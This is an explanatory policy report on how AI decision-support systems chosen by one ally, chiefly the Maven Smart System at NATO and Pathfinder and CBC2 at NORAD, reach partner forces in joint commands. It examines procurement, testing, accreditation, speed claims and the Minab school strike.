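# AI Systems Chosen by One Ally in Joint Military Commands

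## What is an inherited AI system in a joint command?

A joint command is a military headquarters that two or more countries staff and that acts for all of them. NATO has several, with Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE) at the top, and the United States and Canada run one together, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). A coalition is a looser group of countries acting together in one operation, with or without a standing treaty organisation. In both, the members pool networks, maps and intelligence, and the software that connects these may come from whichever member had it first.

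An AI system is inherited when a country's forces use it or rely on it in a joint command but another country originally chose it. The procuring partner is the country that selected, bought and first tested the system. A receiving partner is a country that uses the system, or acts on its outputs, but did not select it. In American usage, which Probasco (2024) follows in *Building the Tech Coalition*, "joint" means across the armed services of one country and "combined" means with allies, so a joint command in this report would be a combined command in a Pentagon document.

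The main working example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's AI-enabled command and targeting software, built mainly by the American company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, which means it finds, ranks and recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google left the programme in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir joined shortly afterwards. CSIS estimates that MSS has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. NATO bought a version, MSS NATO, for its Allied Command Operations in March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement from NCIA, the alliance's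 procurement and communications agency.

### Owning, using, acting on and feeding

A country can own such a system, use it, act on its outputs or feed it data. It can do some of these without the others, so saying that it has "adopted" the system can be misleading.

The owner holds the contract and decides on configuration, updates and access. The US government owns the American version of MSS and Palantir is the developer, according to a Defense News report cited in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Users log in, search, and accept or reject what the software proposes, and they don't have to belong to the owner's forces. When the Pentagon awarded a $480 million contract in 2024 to spread MSS, the first five commands on the list included Northern Command/NORAD, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands poised to scale targeting capabilities via Palantir’s Maven system*.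 The American purchase therefore reached a headquarters that Canadians help to staff.

People can act on a system's outputs without logging in to it. A pilot who flies to a set of coordinates relies on the system that produced them, whether or not the pilot has heard of it. MSS has a function for sharing outputs this way, called Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which tracks what foreign partners are allowed to see and automatically sends releasable products to their networks. CSIS found this description in unpublished Palantir documentation. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, according to an October 2026 Reuters report relayed in Polish by TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. But both countries send officers to NATO headquarters, and an order from there can pass the system's results to a German battalion that has never used it.

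An ally can also feed the system by supplying it with data. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* cites BBC sources who said that some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that NATO intends MSS NATO to spread data feeds from drones and other systems across alliance forces. A country that only supplies data may still find that its drone video contributed to a strike it would not have ordered. Supplying data also raises its own objections. In April 2026, the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he thought it inconceivable that a private firm's employees should have access to the national military database. A government that declines to buy the software avoids owning it, and perhaps using it in its own barracks, but its forces may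 still act on the system's outputs and supply it with data.

### The layers of the Maven Smart System

MSS is a stack of components, and no single company or office built all of it.

The bottom layer of the system is its data feeds: drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS takes that number from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and adds that industry sources say it has risen significantly since. The number doesn't show how old or accurate the data was, or which useful databases were left out. A missing database can matter however many others are connected. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, on land that had once belonged to a military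 compound. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

Computer vision models scan satellite and drone pictures for objects of military interest and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around whatever they detect, for a person to confirm or reject. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and mapping, produced these models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and managed the text-based functions. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes one detection tool, for broad-area surveillance, that is part of the geospatial agency's own Maven programme.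 Several contractors helped to train the models. Probasco, who studied the development of MSS for a Georgetown University research centre, heard from soldiers who had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped, which they could do because company engineers worked beside them. An officer from another army who sees the same yellow box on a partner terminal may not have an engineer nearby or be able to switch the algorithm off.

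Palantir supplies the map interface that brings all this together. The company started as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, the firm that integrated the system, and gained equal standing with it after becoming the main vendor for the interface and workflow software. The map adjusts what each person sees to their role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. This is useful for allies but slightly awkward, because two officers can look at the same target and see different evidence.

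A user can select a target on the map and ask what could hit it. A recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them before the user decides. The user can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and then watch the result. The Pentagon's digital and AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. Central Command says its AI tools generate "points of interest", a phrase that Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) covers everything before a decision to target. That includes location, elevation and description, and a senior defence official has said that MSS can also develop courses of action.

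Users question the language model, the top layer of MSS, in ordinary language. It can look for patterns across thousands of detections or help with the one-page reports that go to superiors. Palantir's software connects the model to the rest of MSS, but the model can come from another company. Until 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in October a spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that month that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building applications choose their own. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the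 Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports his assurance that the change had no operational impact. Even if he is right, an ally that had carefully checked Claude's summaries in the spring would by autumn have had evidence about a model the system no longer used.

The MORSE Corporation, a separate contractor, continuously tested and evaluated the system during its 90-day development cycles. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part in the programme, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. A March 2026 memo from the deputy defence secretary ordered that oversight of MSS move to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which should simplify matters on the American side but does not merge the suppliers. An ally that wants to know whether "Maven" passed its tests has to ask about a particular version of a particular layer and find out which organisation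 can answer.

### What the speed figures count

Much of the public case for MSS rests on speed. The best-known comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding, choosing and striking targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

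The research was extensive, drawing on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024, a visit to a development exercise, and data from MSS. However, the data came from the Corps, and the comparison measures labour. Probasco gives no rate of wrong identifications, having deliberately left out the details of a working military system. Practice targets also have no civilians living nearby. The general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting, so the team had most reason to record efficiency. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each either choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

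General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a Pentagon briefing on 2 March 2026 that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. In Lopez's (2026) account of the briefing, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Caine credited months and in some cases years of planning, spoke of hundreds of preplanned targets, and did not mention Maven. CSIS writes that the United States used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike the targets in the first 24 hours, at ten times the pace previously possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but he named no system in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Other defence officials credited Maven with a part in identifying and striking more than 2,000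 targets in 96 hours.

Sankar, who works for the vendor, makes the boldest claim, which is that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. It seems safe to conclude that MSS played a real part in the campaign. It is much harder to say how much of the pace it accounts for, since the campaign also depended on aircraft, munitions and target lists built up over years.

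A count of targets also leaves out the people at them. The Minab school was struck within those 24 hours, and Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially MSS, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting its deficiencies. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a different account from CNN's sources, who said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them to save time. Both accounts may be true if they describe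 different interfaces. Neither shows that software chose the school by itself.

No wider accounting is available because the United States classifies the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the algorithms' early use in Somalia from December 2017 and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm. The study covers early vision models and provides little evidence about today's full system, but it is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is also more careful.

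### Assurance, testing and accreditation

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, lawful and reliable for a stated use. Test and evaluation produces this evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) distinguishes verification (did the builders build it right?) from validation (did they build the right thing?). It also ties acceptable performance to an operating context, meaning the places, data, tasks and users for which a team designed and tested the system. For example, if a model detects trucks well in open desert, that result justifies confidence only in its ability to detect trucks in open desert.

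Security accreditation is formal permission to run a system on a classified network, and it is based on information security. Security overlaps with safety, since an attacker who poisons training data can make a model both insecure and unsafe. But a system that leaks no classified information can still mistake a school for a barracks. How much of the test evidence an ally gets to see is a separate problem.

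Suppose a captain from country B is on the night shift in a coalition air operations centre, using software that country A chose. The software draws a box around a long shed beside a river, labels it "rocket storage", and lists two of country B's jets first among the available aircraft. They are nine minutes away with fuel to spare. The pictures came from country B's drone. A contractor in country A trained the detection model, mostly on desert scenes, and a language model that country A installed last month wrote the text under the box. An intercepted phone call supports the label, but country A has not released it to country B, so the captain's map shows only that further intelligence exists. She has a valid account on an accredited network but has never seen a test report. She checks country B's list of protected sites, does not find the shed on it, and sends the jets.

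## How did an American system become NATO's?

In the air operations centre example, country A had chosen the software and country B found it there. NATO's purchase of Maven is less clear-cut, because the allies agreed to it. But they did so without inviting rival offers, and the American military had already developed the product and used it for several years.

### A six-month purchase

MSS began in 2021 as an offshoot of Project Maven's image-recognition work, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. The Pentagon wanted to connect databases that different parts of the American military kept separately, so that a staff officer could check a friendly unit's supplies, data on a possible target and reports of local unrest in one place. European Command, the American headquarters in Stuttgart, became one of the users.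 NATO has a worse version of the same problem. Its members have struggled for decades with equipment that doesn't work together, including fuel nozzles that don't fit an ally's tanks. Software that connected incompatible American databases was therefore an obvious thing to try.

A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that Maven was already "active and proven" across nine NATO countries and was contributing to real operations. The representative did not list the countries, and the claim could mean either that their own forces used Maven or that American forces used it there. Either way, SHAPE treated experience with earlier versions as a reason to buy.

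The allies agreed to a sole-source purchase, in which the buyer negotiates with one supplier instead of holding a competition. NCIA finalised it with Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement. That dates the requirement to about September 2024, roughly four months after the Pentagon awarded its own large Maven contract.

Sylvia, an analyst at a London defence think tank, called that pace "insane by defence standards" in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). Sylvia's point was that armed forces typically take years to buy, certify and deploy software, which is usually out of date by then. The speed therefore had a benefit, but a buyer that considers only one system doesn't find out how another would have handled the same tasks.

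NATO is buying its new air command and control platform differently from Maven. NCIA held a competition and gave contracts to Anduril, Palantir and Athea SAS. Each company has to install its product in NATO environments, where the alliance will evaluate it in realistic missions before taking final offers and picking one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*. With Maven, the trials that NATO has described publicly came after the contract was signed.

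### The price, and the figure of 480 million

NATO has not disclosed what it paid. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* reported that neither side commented on the terms when the alliance announced the deal. The value was still not public in October 2026, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026).

Palantir reportedly won a 480 million euro tender with NATO in 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) attributes the figure to Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026).

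The number very probably comes from the contract that the Pentagon awarded in May 2024 to spread MSS among its own commands. Reuters' *Palantir wins $480 million US Army deal for 'Maven' prototype* (2024) reports its value as $480 million. According to the contract notice in AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*, the buyer is the US Army's contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, and the expected completion date is 28 May 2029.

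The NATO version of the story has a different buyer, year and currency, and "tender" is an odd word for a purchase without competitors. NATO could have agreed to the same number by coincidence, which can't be ruled out without a published price. But there is no good reason to use 480 million to estimate what the alliance, or any one member, spent. The figure is out of date even for the United States. Palantir announced in 2025 that the ceiling on its American contract had risen to almost $1.3 billion, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

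### Who decides and who runs it

NATO's members decide by consensus, without voting. A proposal passes when no government objects, and governments often consent by letting a deadline pass in silence. Any one of the 32 could therefore have stopped a purchase that needed the allies' agreement. Members also all pay into shared budgets, known as common funding, under an agreed formula, and their representatives on NATO's committees approve what those budgets pay for.

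The SHAPE representative said the allies agreed, which is consistent with this procedure, but did not name the committee or the budget. If common funding paid for MSS NATO, Germany and France are helping to pay for software they have declined to adopt for their own forces.

These rules give members a good deal of power over whether NATO buys something but much less over what happens afterwards. A government that raises no objection may not have read a test report, and NCIA's announcement of the purchase does not describe the evidence members saw before they agreed. A veto would have kept Maven from every headquarters in Allied Command Operations (ACO), including those whose staff wanted it, so a doubtful government had some reason to allow the purchase and keep the software out of its own forces.

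ACO, which plans and runs NATO's operations, is the customer. It set the requirements, and its staff use the system. NCIA bought the software, delivers it and helps bring new AI models into daily work. Its academy is adding Maven to its courses. Palantir's engineers develop MSS NATO with programmers, data engineers and analysts from NCIA and Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that works on future capabilities.

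Task Force Maven, an office at SHAPE, connects NATO's existing systems to the software and drives the rollout. According to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, it had eight people in 2026, with plans to double, and two US Army officers led it, Colonel Arnel David as director and Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke as chief of AI. Allied Joint Force Command Brunssum, a subordinate headquarters in the Netherlands, has its own Maven task force.

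American officers in NATO posts work for NATO, and the senior staff around them is multinational. A German general, Markus Laubenthal, was SHAPE's chief of staff when NATO announced the purchase, and he publicly supported it. Still, American officers are among the people with the most detailed daily influence over MSS NATO, whose original version the United States developed.

### Bought or inherited?

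David told AFCEA that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system. He said NATO owns all its data, keeps the data on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every software revision and update. Fiona Bradley, who works for Palantir, went further, saying the alliance owns all the MSS NATO software. It isn't clear what ownership means here. A customer can run a licensed program on its own servers and decide when to update it without having the source code. Neither David nor Bradley mentioned source code.

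Even so, NATO's own agency signed the contract rather than inheriting it, and member governments had a chance to refuse. "Receiving partner" is therefore a poor description of the allies' role in the purchase.

It fits the design and the early evidence much better. The United States chose Palantir, shaped the software around its own databases and ran the first tests. In explaining what Maven brings to the alliance, Lubecke cited its "combat-proven track record", which is largely American. Another country had already made the main choices about the system when the allies approved it, and they could accept or reject it but had no rival to compare it with.

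Members also differ in whether they have chosen Palantir for themselves. Britain's defence ministry signed its own £240.6 million agreement with the company on 30 December 2025, for software that can work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies, according to Find a Tender (2026), the British government's procurement site. Germany allowed NATO's purchase but has kept Maven out of its own forces, so "inherited" is close to accurate for a German officer at SHAPE, though less so for a British one.

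### How the NATO version differs

When NATO announced the purchase, it warned against confusing MSS NATO with the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme, which supplies the American system's image-recognition models. The two are related, because Palantir's software is one component of that programme, according to DefenseScoop. But NCIA's description of MSS NATO lists only language models, generative AI and machine learning in general terms, so an ally cannot assume that MSS NATO uses the detection models American soldiers tested.

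The language models differ as well. According to a SHAPE story in the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), MSS NATO supports any AI model, including those of France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, with more planned. Palantir's technology chief mentioned neither company when naming the Pentagon's suppliers in October. SHAPE did not specify the model versions or the tasks they perform. A study of how an OpenAI model summarises reports in the American system may therefore reveal very little about the text that a NATO planner reads. Supporting any model also benefits NATO, since a quarrel between Washington and an American AI company need not change the models SHAPE uses.

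The data is different too. AFCEA reported that David told a conference in Brussels in 2026 that his team had connected 15 systems to MSS in less than a year. Lubecke has described moving data between NATO's joint targeting system, its intelligence software and the software of its operations centres. Years of American use can't show whether these connections work, because the American system doesn't have them.

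The task force has put a lot of effort into restrictions on data. A country that gives intelligence to NATO can limit who sees it and what they do with it. Lubecke gives the example of a commercial image that a country marks as not for targeting. The task force can add a tag to the image's metadata that keeps it out of the targeting screens. Previously, staff had to remember the restriction. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan reports that David has said the system complies with two NATO standards, STANAG 4774, which sets the format of such labels, and STANAG 4778, which covers binding them to the data. If somebody attaches the right tag, this could be an improvement on a warning at the top of an email for a country that supplies data to a system it did not choose.

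NATO staff also build their own applications inside MSS. At a four-day SHAPE event in November 2025, five teams chosen from 31 proposals spent one day training and three days building. A jury at NATO headquarters then picked a tool that helps to detect and sort hostile drones, as NCIA (2025) reported. The jury considered operational relevance, use of data, integration with MSS and whether a team could produce a prototype quickly. None of those criteria measures how often a tool is wrong, which is reasonable for a competition between prototypes but less so if a prototype moves into daily use without that being measured.

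The number of applications is uncertain. David said at the Brussels conference that there were fewer than 50, but on 30 June he wrote that staff had built and deployed more than 50 during 2025. He may have been counting different things. He expects hundreds of people to be building software in the alliance by the end of 2026. MSS NATO has more than 10,000 users, far fewer than the American system. But NATO's own staff are changing it, so a test report on the American version would not cover what they add.

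### From the first exercise to full accreditation

ACO first used MSS NATO in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence 2025, in May 2025, within about two months of the signature. This shows that staff could get the software running quickly, but it is not much evidence that the software is reliable. David said that a later exercise, Steadfast Duel 2025, would be the command's "first real test" of the technology (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). NATO had also planned to show Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise, where members check whether their systems work together. For technical reasons, it would only be demonstrated, without the official testing that other products went through.

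The Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, runs NATO's largest exercises. In August 2025 it hosted training for more than 100 participants, with one course for general users and another for developers. NATO has published no figures on how well participants could spot a wrong answer afterwards. The exercise that followed, Steadfast Duel, was NATO's first to train the joint force commands at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk at the same time.

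Norfolk did not yet have the software in March 2026. Its deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said then that SHAPE and Brunssum already had it and that Norfolk would start integrating it in April or May (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Morley said. His remark is a good reason not to infer from an installation anything more than that a headquarters has the software.

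Steadfast Deterrence 2026 ended on 13 May. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the German commander of the Joint Warfare Centre, said that it had tested Maven's ability to automate the responses of opposing forces and scripting, which means writing the incidents that players in an exercise have to deal with. The Centre had been developing Maven tools for this since at least January, and its staff could show users a working example within days, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2026). This sounds useful for producing exercises, but a tool can write a convincing enemy attack and still be poor at identifying real targets. SHAPE also refers to extensive testing in several exercises over the previous year, so other functions may well have been tested, but it has not published error rates from any of these trials.

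On 22 June 2026 the system reached what SHAPE calls full technical operational capability. Four days later Bart van Miert, NCIA's acting chief operating officer, wrote to SHAPE's vice chief of staff, the French general Ludovic Pinon de Quincy, that MSS NATO had met all of ACO's requirements. The milestone therefore means that the agency that delivered the software judged that its customer got what it had asked for. SHAPE's announcement doesn't list the requirements, so a member government can't tell from it how much the letter shows about safety. The letter is evidence of safety if ACO required a certain accuracy in a certain setting, but it shows only that the system has connections, user accounts and a working map if those were all ACO required.

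Rozouvan and AFCEA both left out the word "technical" and wrote of "full operational capability", which sounds as if the whole command now had the system and could fight with it. But SHAPE said in the same announcement that the milestone prepared the way for further installation across ACO's subordinate headquarters. NATO was more specific when it declared an initial operating capability for a land command system. Allied Command Transformation explained that this confirmed installation, testing and training at two headquarters, in Izmir and Brunssum.

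Security accreditation was a separate decision, made by the NATO Security Accreditation Board. David's team had earlier taken less than six months to obtain an authority to operate on NATO's secure network, and the board's full accreditation in June 2026 cleared MSS NATO for the alliance's classified network. David described this as full authorisation to operate the system "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". That is presumably right about security, but SHAPE's announcement mentions neither NATO's principles of responsible use for AI nor the board that reviews them.

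MSS NATO has continued to change since then. On 9 July NATO's start-up accelerator, DIANA, announced the ten companies it had picked some weeks earlier to add planning and analysis tools to the system. David put the number of applications at 425. Each company receives €100,000 and must demonstrate its product in a simulated setting by December 2026, after which NATO commands will assess it, according to NATO DIANA (2026). Van Miert wrote his letter before any of these tools had gone into service, so the letter is not evidence of how well they work.

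## How do two-nation commands and coalitions take on one member's AI?

NATO has an agency that buys software for the whole alliance, and NATO members had a chance to object to Maven. Canada and the United States modernise NORAD mainly through the working relationship between their air forces, according to the Government of Canada's *NORAD Authorities and Operations*. The American air force is much larger, and it runs the programmes behind NORAD's two best-documented AI tools. Canada is therefore closer than most NATO members to using AI that its ally chose.

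### One general, two commands

Canada and the United States formally established NORAD in 1958 to defend the continent's airspace. It warns of attacks by aircraft, missiles or spacecraft, and intercepts aircraft and cruise missiles. In 2006 the two countries added maritime warning, which means passing on intelligence about threats approaching by sea. NORAD answers equally to both governments, and about 1,000 members of the Canadian Armed Forces support its work.

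NORAD's commander also leads US Northern Command, an American command that defends US territory and helps civilian authorities in emergencies. General Gregory Guillot of the US Air Force holds both jobs, and both commands have their headquarters at Peterson Space Force Base in Colorado. NORAD's deputy commander, Lieutenant General Iain Huddleston, is Canadian.

NORAD and Northern Command have separate legal authority, though the same general led both in February 2023. The separation mattered that month, when fighters shot down several unidentified objects over North America. Over Yukon, US aircraft shot one down under NORAD's authority, at the Canadian prime minister's direction and with the US president's agreement. Over Lake Huron, NORAD sent Canadian and American fighters to identify an object, but aircraft under Northern Command's authority shot it down.

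The staffs are harder to separate. Guillot (2026), in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, told the US Senate that Americans and Canadians work "side by side" on the missions of both commands. A commander who leads both also has good reason to want one picture of the sky, since a disagreement between two systems could delay urgent decisions. So if the Pentagon chooses software for Northern Command, Canadians may end up relying on it even though neither Canada nor NORAD decided to use it.

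### Pathfinder

In 2015 a man landed a gyrocopter, a small rotor aircraft, outside the US Capitol after air defences failed to pick it out. NORAD later fed that day's sensor data into Pathfinder, a tool that combines readings from separate systems and uses machine learning to look for objects of interest. General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD and Northern Command, said Pathfinder found the gyrocopter easily, according to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021).

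This is encouraging, but a replay is a fairly easy test because the engineers already know what is in the data. It doesn't measure how many birds and rain clouds the same settings would flag on an ordinary day.

Pathfinder's main attraction was that it used data NORAD already had. VanHerck said the command had previously used only 2% of the data from radars across Canada and Alaska, while Pathfinder took in all of it, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission With Rapid Distribution of Data*. Defense Daily likewise reported that about 98% of the data from the North Warning System, the chain of radars across the Arctic, had gone unanalysed. The old filters removed a lot of clutter for good reason, so the number of real threats found need not rise in proportion to the data.

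The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, built the Pathfinder prototype with NORAD and Northern Command in a little over a year. The US Air Force then gave the software company Kinetica a five-year contract worth up to $100 million. Host reported in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that Canada made a one-time payment of about $5 million for the 2021 financial year. A NORAD spokesperson said it was Canada's first payment towards Pathfinder. The prototype existed by then, so Canada was paying to help continue a project that American agencies had already shaped.

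Canada uses Pathfinder, provides a small part of its funding, and supplies some of its data from the radars it operates in the Canadian part of the North Warning System.

Whoever sets the filters in such a system decides what both countries notice. Tom Karako, a missile defence analyst at CSIS, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that NORAD had been using its radars to look for objects resembling bombers or ballistic missiles and filtering out things that floated like balloons. He blamed this for the trouble with the Chinese surveillance balloon of early 2023. Canada's government maintains that NORAD successfully detected and tracked that balloon, so Karako may have overstated the case. But the government also acknowledges that NORAD later changed its procedures to see small, slow objects better. Machine learning makes such filters more capable but can make it harder for a Canadian officer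 to find out why something never appeared on the screen.

### Cloud-based command and control in North Bay

The second tool, software called CBC2, is in Canada. *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud-based command-and-control system* (Government of Canada, January 2024) announced a demonstration of it at the Canadian Air Defence Sector in North Bay, Ontario. The sector exercises tactical control for NORAD's Canadian region, which includes directing fighters towards unidentified aircraft. CBC2 is part of the US Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

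CBC2 combines many data feeds, applies AI to them and develops courses of action for a commander to consider. In North Bay, these could involve Canadian fighters over Canadian territory, so the software has some influence over how Canada defends its airspace, even though a person makes the decision.

Senior Canadian officers welcomed CBC2. Huddleston, then commander of the Canadian region, called it "a technological leap we are all excited to see come online". Canada counts its contribution as part of its 20-year, C$38.6 billion plan to modernise NORAD. About C$4.1 billion of that is for command, control and communications, but the government has not said in these announcements how much goes to CBC2.

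Canadian operators were also due to comment on the software before fully switching to it. The US Air Force planned to follow its normal method of having programmers work with users and release frequent updates. NORAD said releases in Alaska, Hawaii and Washington would follow during 2024 and into 2025, so complaints from North Bay could have improved the software before those sectors received it. This is more influence than a receiving partner usually has, but less than the power to block an update or insist on seeing the test results, and NORAD mentioned neither power.

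The software's status at the time of the announcement is somewhat unclear. The Canadian headline used the word "introduces", the text described a demonstration, and an undated NORAD headline described the sector as deploying the system. That headline may well refer to the same event, so the announcements show that the software was demonstrated and that a switch to it was planned, but not that it was in daily use.

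### Maven and the 2027 budget request

Guillot announced in August 2024 that Northern Command was moving to the Maven Smart System and expected to finish that autumn. He wanted to share live targeting, logistics and other data with the other American regional commands, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. He said the software would help to "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands".

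In his announcement, Guillot named only Northern Command and did not say what would happen at NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command. The Pentagon's 2024 Maven contract covered "Northern Command/NORAD", which is good evidence that officials had both in mind, but it doesn't establish that a Canadian on watch has a Maven account. Guillot's March 2026 Senate statement does not mention Maven.

Public sources provide good documentation of NORAD's use of Pathfinder and the demonstration of CBC2 in North Bay. They also document MSS at Northern Command. It is reasonable to infer that NORAD uses MSS in its own missions too, because the two commands share a commander and staff. Even if NORAD has never formally adopted MSS, Canadians who work on Northern Command's missions could be acting on its outputs.

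The US Air Force asked for $39.2 million in its 2027 budget request for a new item called "NORAD & USNORTHCOM Experimentation", according to Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization*. The money would modernise data centres so that they can run AI that drafts operation plans, summarises intelligence and combines data from different sources. Analysts would get "AI driven dashboards and alerts".

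Vincent Carchidi, who wrote the Forecast International analysis, thinks the Air Force wants to apply lessons from Maven. That is plausible because the functions are very similar, but the passage he quotes from the budget documents doesn't name Maven as the software. The passage's examples include border monitoring and the detection of illicit trafficking, which fit Northern Command's work on the US southern border much better than NORAD's work in the air. If Congress pays for the data centres, NORAD could get computing power designed largely for the American command's needs.

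### Canada's voice

Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence has been studying NORAD's modernisation. In its *Evidence* (2025), James Fergusson of the University of Manitoba discussed Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. He warned that without a meaningful Canadian contribution, NORAD could end up "operationally subordinate to a U.S. command", with Canada "in the dark".

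Fergusson's argument depends on when Canada gets information. On missile defence, Canada has historically gained access to American information only after formally negotiating its participation, so it has had to decide whether to join before learning much about what it would be joining. The same could happen with AI if Washington shared test results only with participants.

Other witnesses worried less. Karako considered it good news that one general leads both Northern Command and NORAD. When an MP raised the risk of subordination, Christopher Coates, a retired Canadian general who had served in Colorado Springs, replied that "I don't think it matters" so long as Canada is competent, willing and active. Gaëlle Rivard Piché, who heads a Canadian defence institute, supported close cooperation but wanted to make sure that the United States alone would not control the new defences.

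These witnesses mostly discussed missiles and radars, so their testimony is indirect evidence about software. It is still relevant because Golden Dome will need software to combine sensor data and advise on what to shoot down. Karako called that software layer the most important part to get right. According to Guillot's statement, Northern Command, not NORAD, now drives Golden Dome's operational requirements.

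In January 2026, Jonathan Quinn, who is responsible for continental defence policy, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence that Canada needed AI to process data from new and existing sensors and to speed up decisions in a crisis. He described relations with American counterparts in Colorado and at the Pentagon as extremely constructive. In the public part of the hearing, recorded in the committee's *Evidence* (2026), nobody mentioned Maven, and the MPs did not ask who tests the AI that NORAD uses. Canada may have a good answer to that question in classified channels.

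Canada takes part in talks with the United States on modernising command and control. In August 2026 Huddleston joined Guillot and the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command at the opening of annual talks that included the subject, as a photograph published by Air Combat Command (2026) records. But in May the Pentagon had paused its participation in the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, a senior forum for the two countries.

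Canada's territory is probably its greatest source of influence. Guillot told American lawmakers in 2025 that without Canadian radar sites the United States would lose much of its ability to detect threats from the north, according to Defense One's *How NORAD could be hurt by US-Canada tensions*. Either country can also end the NORAD agreement on 12 months' notice, as Small Wars Journal notes, but it's hard to imagine Ottawa threatening to leave over a missing test report. This leverage is more useful for getting a seat in negotiations than for settling a dispute about one algorithm.

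### Networks and embedded officers

Even in a looser coalition with no shared commander or budget, one member's AI can reach the others through a shared network. The country that leads an operation often supplies the main network, and its partners log in because the orders and maps are there. If that country adds an AI tool to the map, its partners see the tool's results too. Partners can avoid the AI by staying off the network, but they then also lose the shared picture of the operation.

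The country that hosts a base can also be the partner that receives the other's software. Canada is in this position at North Bay, a Canadian base that is taking on a system from an American programme.

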